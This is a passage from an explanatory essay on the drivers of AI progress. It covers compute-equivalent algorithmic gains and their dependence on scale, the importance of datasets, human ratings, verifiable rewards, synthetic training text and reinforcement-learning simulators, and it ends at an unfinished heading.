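The speedrun also shows how much trial and error an improvement can take, even when tests are quick. After interviewing two prolific contributors, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% gain takes around 16 hours of human work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how a group of Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds. At 45 minutes a run, one machine can do 32 runs a day. At 1.43 minutes it can do about 1,000, not counting the time to prepare the software, so each record speeds up the search for the next one. With large models, according to METR, researchers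 may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before they know whether a new pretraining method works at the largest scale.

### Showing that an idea works and deciding to use it

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI companies had run short of ideas. In the 1990s, he said, computing power was the bottleneck, because researchers had good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thought computing power was plentiful enough by 2025 that proving an idea might not require much more. As examples, he cited AlexNet, which used two GPUs, and the transformer paper, in which no experiment used more than 64 GPUs, equal by his estimate to about two modern ones. He also cited residual networks and suggested that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had not needed the most computing power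 either. He accepted that building the best possible system does take more.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the transformer had not become famous at once. Researchers adopted it because it kept working as they tested it with more computing power. Patel asked how a company with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without the resources of the largest laboratories. Sutskever agreed about the history but thought that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough resources. He said it had raised $3 billion, while its rivals had to spend much of their larger budgets on serving customers and developing products. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that rivals divided their computing power among many projects. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion because he led a company with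 fewer chips than its competitors.

Barnett's figure for the transformer supports Sutskever on the cost of a first demonstration. But Sutskever's examples leave out the cost of finding these ideas among the ones that failed. Suppose a laboratory has 50 ideas, a small test of each costs one unit of computing, and a large test costs 100. If the small tests rule out all but five, the laboratory spends

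50 × 1 + 5 × 100 = 550 units

to find the winner, although the first paper about it may report a single unit. If the small tests rule out nothing, the bill is 5,050. Patel's objection is therefore strongest for ideas whose advantage changes with the size of the model, since those are the ones that small tests are most likely to misjudge.

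## Do better algorithms pay off only with more compute?

Some improvements save the same share of compute in every training run, while others save a larger share in larger runs. When a field is scaling up quickly, the growing value of an old idea can look like a stream of new ones. Much of the measured progress in language models since 2012 seems to come from improvements that save more at larger scale.

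### Constant and growing gains

Suppose that training a model with an old algorithm takes compute C, and that a new algorithm gets the same result with only

C ÷ f(C)

Then f(C) is the new algorithm's compute-equivalent gain. "Algorithm" here includes the design of the network, the training method and the split of compute between model size and data.

An improvement is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same for every C. If f(C) is always 2, for example, the new algorithm halves the bill for both a student and a large company. An improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C. If f(C) is 1 for the student and 100 for the company, the student saves nothing and the company saves 99%.

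The difference comes from how a language model's loss falls as compute grows. Over a wide range it roughly follows a power law:

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. An algorithm that lowers a but leaves α alone gives a constant gain. One that raises α makes the loss fall faster as compute grows, so its gain keeps growing.

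### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected the test losses, sizes, training data and publication dates of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which every weight and every token becomes more effective by a fixed factor each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a reduction in compute of about 22,000 times, though later papers usually give the starting year as 2012.

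Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. Their data showed no gain of even 10,000 times, and they warned that recent innovations might do little for small models. They also tried formulas whose exponents changed over time. These fitted almost as well, so they could not tell from the data whether the gains were constant or growing.

The main criticism is that the formula attributes gains that came from scale to the passage of time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from 2026, gives an example. Suppose the field switches to transformers in 2018 and makes no further algorithmic improvements until 2025, but the transformer's advantage over the older design becomes ten times larger as models grow. Ho's method would still record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years.

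Ho's own figure for the transformer suggests that something like this happened. The fitted gain is almost constant, at 6.6 times at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 times at 10²⁵. If the real gain grew with scale, the formula could only have counted that growth as part of the yearly trend.

In image recognition too, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on the first guess had halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.67 months for 88%. The last rate is too fast to be believable as a general one, but the 44-fold saving Hernandez and Brown measured at AlexNet's level of accuracy might still have been very different at a harder target.

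Estimates of algorithmic progress may also be biased, because laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that controlled experiments show loss falling much faster with added data than Ho's fit implies. Taken at face value, the mismatch would mean that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the bias could instead make the rate too low.

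### Putting old parts back into a new network

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold efficiency gain experimentally. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper.

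The differences were small. Normalising the numbers before each block of layers instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain. A common variant of the Adam optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain over the basic method, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

The newer components helped even less in combination. Putting back four older ones at once had an effect of only a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 3.55. Parts of a network probably suit each other, so an old part does worse in a modern network than it did among the parts of its own time. Multiplying the results of separate ablations therefore exaggerates progress.

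Gundlach's group also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before transformers. The whole gain, including the change of architecture, was 7.9 times. Published estimates for three other improvements raise the total to about 76:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

The factor of 2 is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The factor of 3 is for better training text, and the factor of 1.6 is for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That still leaves a factor of 290 between the experiments and Ho's estimate.

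### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

The missing factor might appear only in larger models, so the group trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. Above a floor of 1.9, the losses followed these curves:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two models' losses equal shows that the transformer's gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed, grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. At a loss of 5.3, roughly equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a loss of 4.4, or about 81 tokens, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about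 77 times.

A "retro" transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the 0.093 of the modern version. Changing the optimiser hardly affected the exponent either. In these experiments, the improvements made since 2017 shifted the curve, but only the transformer made it much steeper.

### How large a model, and how much text?

Gundlach and colleagues count one other scale-dependent improvement, which corrected a mistake. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along power laws as compute, data and model size increase. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of this result to the range over which it holds, which lets researchers use cheaper models to predict how an expensive one will perform.

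Kaplan's group advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a laboratory would make its model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis with larger models and more careful training. They concluded that model and data should grow at the same rate, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. Their rule is called Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it. Later studies traced Kaplan's mistake to using small models, leaving the weights that turn tokens into numbers out of the count of model size, and fixing the length of the warm-up period at the start of training.

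Kaplan's mistake made little difference at first, because by Gundlach's formula the two rules perform about equally well with 10¹⁹ FLOP. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens of text, while the formula fitted to the Chinchilla experiments gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. The Kaplan model would do no better than a well-balanced one trained with 3.7 times less compute. This estimate applies to real models only if their developers followed Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

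### Where the progress came from

The group then extended all its results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. The total gain over LSTMs comes to 3,360 times. Since gains multiply, the natural way to divide up the credit is by their logarithms, which add:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
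| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

In base 10, the logarithms of 352, 3.7 and 3,360 are 2.55, 0.57 and 3.53, so the two scale-dependent changes account for

(2.55 + 0.57) ÷ 3.53 ≈ 88%

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's. Better data, the many improvements the group did not test, and errors in the extrapolation could all contribute to the difference.

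The gain from better algorithms is much smaller when compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares the two cases using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold along the actual path of growing compute, but only 155-fold for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers at the start of the period.

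### Ideas whose value appears late

An idea can be available for years before anyone has enough compute to notice that it matters. For example, a laboratory with only 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute had nothing to gain from the Chinchilla rule. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the rule came late partly for this reason, and partly because finding the mistake it corrected required many large training runs.

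The transformer fits this pattern less well. It reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a GTX 580 running at full speed could do in ten minutes. The LSTM would take under an hour and a half to reach the same loss. A researcher in 2011 who had thought of the transformer could have seen this eightfold reduction in compute in an afternoon, although such small tests would have understated the idea's value.

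Gundlach and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones. Laboratories would probably discard such an algorithm after the first tests. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning is somewhat like this, because the method rewards correct answers and a weak model produces too few of them to learn from. No experiment has yet measured how the method's gain changes with compute.

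More compute also makes such ideas easier to find and can reduce the skill needed to recognise them. Forethought argues that if transformers had not been discovered until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which would still have been impossible to miss. At small scale, the same bad implementation might have lost to a well-tuned LSTM.

### Progress compared with what?

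If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models' gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2, so its growth rate is zero.

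For forecasting, the second comparison is usually more useful, because laboratories have already replaced LSTMs and need to know how much next year's ideas will add to the methods they use now. Most published rates do not allow this comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measures progress by performance on tests instead of by loss, still assumes that gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to check.

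### How far the experiments can be trusted

The models in the scaling runs were tiny by current standards. The smallest had 1.6 million weights, nearly all of them in the table that stores 32 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Kaplan's group went wrong partly by drawing conclusions from small models, and Gundlach's results may have the same problem.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer, although they found that two layers performed worse at the sizes they tested. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the group found very little written about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the networks read only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers probably gain more from long texts than LSTMs do.

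The extrapolation is the weakest part of the estimate. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 estimate is for a budget about 100,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents have a large effect. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860 times, even if the curves still matched the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes would account for most of the gain in either case. The figure of 3,360 could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the finding that transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with compute is much firmer. A 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol found the same for speech models.

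### What later work adds

Anson Ho, first author on the 22,000-fold estimate, largely accepts the point about scale in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He writes that almost all existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading. But he objects to extrapolating so far from one small study, and notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms.

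*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, partly supports both views. Its experiments used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and combined public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Newer recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and newer text cut it by a factor of 12. The gain from six years of recipes is small, as Gundlach's ablations would suggest. But every recipe used a transformer, and the article says larger runs might reveal gains that these missed.

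Other results suggest that mixture-of-experts is also a scale-dependent improvement, like the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach's group counted it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. Counting even the factor of 2 as scale-dependent would raise the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%.

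Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found another improvement of this kind in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They start training with a shallower transformer and add layers partway through. At 10²⁰ FLOP this gave a gain of 1.55 times over a standard transformer. They then trained a model with eight times the compute of any used to fit the curve. Its loss matched the curve's prediction, and the gain had grown to 1.8 times. Their projection of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP extrapolates more than 8,000 times further and is much less certain. They also say that improvements with a constant gain are more common.

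A commenter on the forum post *We run out of data in 2028-2031* says that changes much like those in Gundlach's ablations made a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights about ten times more efficient. For the 3.6-million-weight model, multiplying the separate gains gives about three times. If the changes are the same, some of the gains thought to be constant also grow with model size. The comparison is informal, though, and extra changes could also explain the larger gain.

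### Progress without more compute

Algorithms can also improve a great deal at a fixed scale, as the NanoGPT speedrun showed. A related project, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, matched GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks for about $73 in 2026, when GPT-2 had cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough guess at where this 600-fold saving came from:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 8 (better data) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) = 600

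Even by that guess, software and data together made a GPT-2-level model 100 times cheaper, although the learning algorithms contributed only a factor of 5 of that.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept Gundlach's result that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs.

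The speedrun is some evidence for this, although its contestants relied mostly on published techniques. Nobody has seen what a whole field would find if its compute stayed fixed for a decade.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument that compute matters more than clever design is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton considers their advantage large and attributes it to the exponential fall in the cost of computation. He argues that most researchers work as if their compute were constant, which makes it attractive to build human knowledge into a system. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and general methods overtake those built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition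 and computer vision.

The comparison of LSTMs with transformers supports the claim about time. A researcher who compared the two at a single compute budget would have measured a gain of 8 or 29 times and missed that the gain was still growing with compute. A method that makes better use of extra compute has a larger long-run advantage than tests at today's scale suggest.

It does not test Sutton's main contrast, between general methods and built-in human knowledge, because LSTMs and transformers are both general methods that learn from text, and neither contains grammar rules written by a linguist. The results also do not mean that researchers can simply wait for more compute. Someone still had to invent the transformer. On Gundlach's figures, a laboratory that had kept LSTMs and Kaplan's rule of thumb for dividing up its budget would have needed hundreds or thousands of times as much compute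 in 2023 to match its rivals.

Sutton's argument relies on computation getting cheaper. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold. So most of the recent growth has come from bigger budgets, which can stop growing much more suddenly than chips stop improving.

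## Does each new approach wait for a new kind of data?

Some researchers think good data has usually been harder to get than good algorithms. On this view, machine learning changes direction when a new source of data becomes available, and the methods applied to it are often decades old.

### Old algorithms and young datasets

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge in 2016, the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared six famous results. For each one, he counted how many years earlier its main algorithm was first proposed and how many years earlier its main dataset became available.

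| Result | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under a year |
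| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet nears human level at classifying objects, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | A collection of over 50 Atari games, 2 years |

The algorithms behind the breakthroughs were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that such algorithms are often already published, but that researchers can't demonstrate their potential until they have a large, high-quality dataset. If so, prioritizing datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster.

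The comparison is lopsided because it dates every algorithm from its earliest ancestor but some datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents count as one year old because of an update in 2010, although Wikipedia had been online since 2001. Several algorithms would be young too if they were dated by their latest version. GoogLeNet was a new design in 2014, and DeepMind first published its deep-network version of Q-learning in 2013.

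The same method would make chips look like the bottleneck. The graphics card used for AlexNet had been on sale for less than two years when the network won, so it was newer than the ImageNet collection. The comparison also leaves out the 480 purpose-built chess chips with which Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Like Krauss's list of discoveries, it includes only successes, so it can't show how many new datasets produced no advance.

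Better evidence would be a case where several different methods began to work at about the same time on modest hardware. Face recognition in the late 1990s may be one. According to SciLogs' *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, which reports a talk by the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros, the breakthroughs came from three different algorithms and took relatively little processing power. If no single algorithm was essential and the computers were ordinary, data is the most likely explanation.

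### Four breakthroughs and four sources

The machine-learning researcher Jack Morris made a broader version of the argument in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (Freethink, 2025). He lists four breakthroughs, each the first to use a particular source of data at scale. AlexNet used ImageNet, transformers used the text of the web, chatbots used people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models used programs that check answers automatically. The methods were arguably all available by the 1990s. He suggests video and robots as possible next sources.

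Morris also thinks particular inventions matter little. Without the transformer, researchers might have settled for LSTMs or something else that could learn from the same text. He cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed about as well as BERT, an early transformer, trained on the same data. He infers that each dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it.

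There may be such a limit, but a field can take a long time to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much as extra compute to progress on ImageNet. Most of them saved compute rather than data, which is evidence against the idea that data was the only thing holding researchers back. Architectures that perform equally well at one size may also differ at another. The LSTM's growing disadvantage in Gundlach's experiments suggests that settling for it would have required much more compute.

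### Web text

A language model learns from web text by predicting each token from the ones before it. Each token serves as the label for the text before it, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Grammar, facts and arithmetic each help predict some of this text, so the model learns a little of each from this one task.

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, and AI researchers mostly just selected which text to use. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, copies web pages and gives the copies away. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, which gave it millions of free judgements of quality. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts a public imitation of that collection at about 9 billion tokens.

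Google had used 200 times as many tokens for its translation system in 2005. So there was plenty of text 14 years before GPT-2, but no practical way to train such a model on it. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations. If a good processor of 2005 managed 10¹⁰ a second, a thousand of them would have needed

2 × 10²¹ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁰) = 2 × 10⁸ seconds

or more than six years. The transformer did not exist either. And Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, trace the modern form of pretraining only to 2018. Web text was necessary for language models, but it was not the last requirement to arrive.

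*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that newer text collections saved more compute than newer training recipes did, which seems to support Morris. But most of those collections are selections from the same Common Crawl, and by 2025 their makers were training a separate model to predict which documents would be most useful. Much of the gain therefore came from better methods of choosing among old pages, which could equally be called better algorithms. Epoch AI avoids the problem by counting better data and better algorithms together as software progress.

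### Human ratings

Predicting web text teaches a model to continue a document, which is often different from giving a helpful answer. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. In the usual version, the scores have to fit the rule

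P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The language model then writes many answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF was in use by 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Morris dates it, to his knowledge, to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked answers to roughly 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

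These ratings were a new kind of data, but the field had arguably not been waiting for them. A company could have paid for 33,000 rankings in almost any year, but it first needed a model whose answers were worth ranking, and someone had to think of using the rankings as a training signal. As with ImageNet, deciding to collect the data was a large part of the new idea.

### Problems with checkable answers

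When a maths problem has a known answer, a short program can replace the rater. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out a solution, a program checks the result, and the model gets a reward only if the result is right. Because the reward depends only on the result, training can strengthen whatever steps tend to work, including ones that no person wrote down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other tasks that allow such checks, among them code with tests, formal proofs and games.

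Much of the material is old. School textbooks have had answers at the back for generations, and programmers have tested code for as long as there have been computers. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes gathering more than a million science and maths problems with pictures from open sources and school collections. The method developed over several years. *SmolTulu* (2024) traces it to STaR, in which a model learned from its own reasoning in 2022, two years before OpenAI's o1.

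The missing ingredient was probably a model that could solve some of the problems already. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

When p is 0.1%, that is 1.6%, so the model almost never gets a reward to learn from. When p is 20%, it is 97%. The Seed team removed problems that its model never solved and those it solved more than 75% of the time. A collection of problems is therefore useful only to models within a certain range of ability, and reaching that range took web text and a lot of compute.

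Even people who stress data disagree about how to classify the switch to verifiable rewards. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) calls it one of the few truly algorithmic improvements of recent years, but adds that it depends vitally on the datasets. Verifiable rewards also work for a narrower range of tasks than human ratings do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that ratings are still necessary where quality is subjective or depends on context.

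### Models that write their own training text

A checker turns computing time into data, because every correct solution the model finds becomes a new training example. Laboratories now do something similar with ordinary text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes how this began with small models trained on stories written by larger ones, and how later work rewrote existing web pages in more useful forms.

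In November 2026 a university in Abu Dhabi released *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models. Four trained on a collection of 22 trillion tokens. Models or programs had generated about 10 trillion of the tokens used for the family. The team started from about 250 million maths problems, more than 80% of them produced by programs, and had other models write solutions. It did not check most of the answers, reasoning that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid work.

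A model needs about two operations per weight to generate a token and six per weight to train on one. If a model with 8 billion weights generates text for one with 70 billion, each token takes 16 billion operations to generate and 420 billion to train on. Using a larger model to generate the text may not help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that rewrites by a 70-billion-weight model were no better for training than rewrites by an 8-billion-weight one. A laboratory with spare chips can therefore make more text with little compute compared with training on it, so it is no longer clear whether a shortage of text is a shortage of data or of compute.

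How much real text this can replace is another matter. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, gave a model with 300 million weights only 200 million tokens of web text, but as much training time as it could use. Another model rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss on unseen web text from 3.55 to 3.41, about the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much real text. The average original had 1,243 tokens and the average rewrite 708, so the generated text came to

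32 × 708 ÷ 1,243 ≈ 18

times the original. Eighteen generated tokens did the work of about half a real one, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to add much. A different method, which inserted explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, did better, at 1.80 times.

Some of this benefit may have come from the rewriting model, which had learned from far more text than the student. Yang and colleagues ruled that out by training the generator on the same documents as the student. The student, a model with 3 billion weights, still achieved a significant part of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. So models can learn more from a fixed collection of text than they do by training on it repeatedly.

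Mixtures of real and generated text worked best in most of these experiments. Kang's group trained over 1,000 models and found that, given enough data, those trained on one part rewritten text to two parts web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone gave no speedup, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

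That share may not hold for larger models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share of generated text rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion weights to 25% for one with 6 billion. But Kang's projections suggest that larger models tolerate less of it. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixtures and predicted that the best one at 1.5 billion weights would be the worst at 32 billion, because web text becomes more valuable as models grow.

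### What generated text leaves out

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that generated text can help a model learn because the model has limited computing power, even though processing a dataset cannot add information about the world to it. For example, whether a large number is prime follows from the number itself, but a model that cannot do the whole calculation at once may still learn from seeing it worked out. The K2-Horizon team applied the same idea to web pages by adding questions, such as how often the letter "g" occurs, with answers calculated by a program.

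Facts are different, because no calculation can recover a fact that is missing from both the source text and the generating model. *It's All Training* (2026) trained models only on generated text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. When asked about subjects from those articles, the largest model declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable statements were right. On subjects from other Wikipedia articles, it declined 67% of the time, and only 62% of its checkable statements were right. A model of similar working size trained on the web declined 7% of the time on those other subjects and got 81% right.

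A modest amount of new source material can improve a model considerably. The same group took about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and encyclopedia articles, expanded them to 460 million, and trained a smaller model on the result. The model's score on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. But rewriting can lose information, and *AFCS* (2026) lists table rows and exact dates among the details that generated text tends to omit.

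Somebody also has to have recorded the facts. Generated accounts of landslides, however realistic, could not replace the missing sensor readings.

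## Do agents and robots wait on simulators, environments and robot data?

A language model can learn from text people wrote years ago, because nothing the model does changes that text. A robot loading a dishwasher changes its situation with every movement. If it grips a plate a centimetre too high, the plate tilts, and the next camera image may look like nothing in the recordings it learned from. Systems that act therefore usually need somewhere to try things out, which researchers call an environment, as well as examples to imitate. An environment can be a video game, a simulated kitchen, a copy of a software project or the physical world.

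### Learning from consequences

An agent, meaning any system that acts, can learn some of what it needs from recordings. Suppose a robot has learned from recordings to choose the right movement 99% of the time. Its chance of making 100 movements without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After the first error, it may be in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it will probably make more errors. Recordings of people correcting mistakes help, but only the agent's own attempts show which mistakes it tends to make.

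Reinforcement learning uses those attempts in a loop:

1. The environment supplies an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of the robot's joints.
2. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action.
3. The action changes the environment, which supplies a new observation and a reward, such as 1 if the plate is in the rack and 0 otherwise.
4. The agent continues until the attempt, called an episode, ends.
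5. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the new policy starts another episode.

Because the policy keeps changing, the agent keeps reaching new situations, and nobody can collect all the data in advance. The supply of experience depends on the environment:

hours of experience = copies of the environment × speed relative to real time × hours of training

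A simulated robot can run faster than real time, and extra copies require only more computing time, whereas a second physical robot costs about as much as the first.

### Backgammon and Atari

Backgammon was an early success partly because its environment is easy to build. A program needs only the rules and simulated dice. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM introduced TD-Gammon, a small neural network that learned by playing against itself. After more than a million games, it played nearly as well as the best human players. Few other tasks had an environment this easy to build, and researchers who each built their own could not easily compare results.

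*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave them a shared one. It connects learning programs to an emulator, software that imitates the Atari 2600 games console, and so to hundreds of games that people had designed to be challenging. DeepMind used it to train a network that looked at the screen and estimated how many points each possible move would eventually bring. The estimates had to satisfy a rule from the 1980s called Q-learning:

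value of a move = points now + 0.99 × value of the best next move

Training adjusted the network to reduce the difference between the two sides. In 2013 DeepMind's program learned seven games and beat earlier learning programs at six of them and an expert player at three. The 2015 version learned 49 games, with about 38 days' worth of play for each, and scored at least 75% as well as a professional games tester at 29 of them. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) calls it the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

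The field was probably not waiting only for the Atari environment, although DeepMind's first result came just 17 months after it. The emulator inside the environment dates from 1996, so somebody could have built a similar one by 1998. But researchers would probably still have had to wait for GPU-trained convolutional networks, which only began winning contests in 2011. Programs that tried the same games with hand-designed features did worse than DeepMind's network.

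### Thousands of simulated robots

A robot simulator calculates how bodies move, collide and slip. MuJoCo, released in 2012, became popular but required a paid licence until DeepMind bought it and made it free in 2021. OpenAI Gym (2016) gave Atari games, MuJoCo robots and other environments the same basic commands, one to start an episode and one to take an action. A researcher could test one learning program on dozens of tasks without rewriting it.

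Most simulators ran on CPUs while the network trained on a GPU, so data had to move back and forth between the two. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) ran both the physics and the training on the same GPU in *Isaac Gym*, and reported training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with a CPU simulator.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used this approach to train thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20, and then worked on the real robot. Even if the simulation ran no faster than real time, 4,096 robots would gather 57 days of experience in 20 minutes. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) simulated 4,096 copies of a small humanoid called Bez.

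The GPU simulator set the pace here but wasn't strictly necessary, because an ordinary processor could have run the same physics. At a thousandth of the speed, the 20-minute run would have taken two weeks. A researcher who needed 50 attempts to get the rewards right would have waited nearly two years instead of a day.

### From simulation to reality

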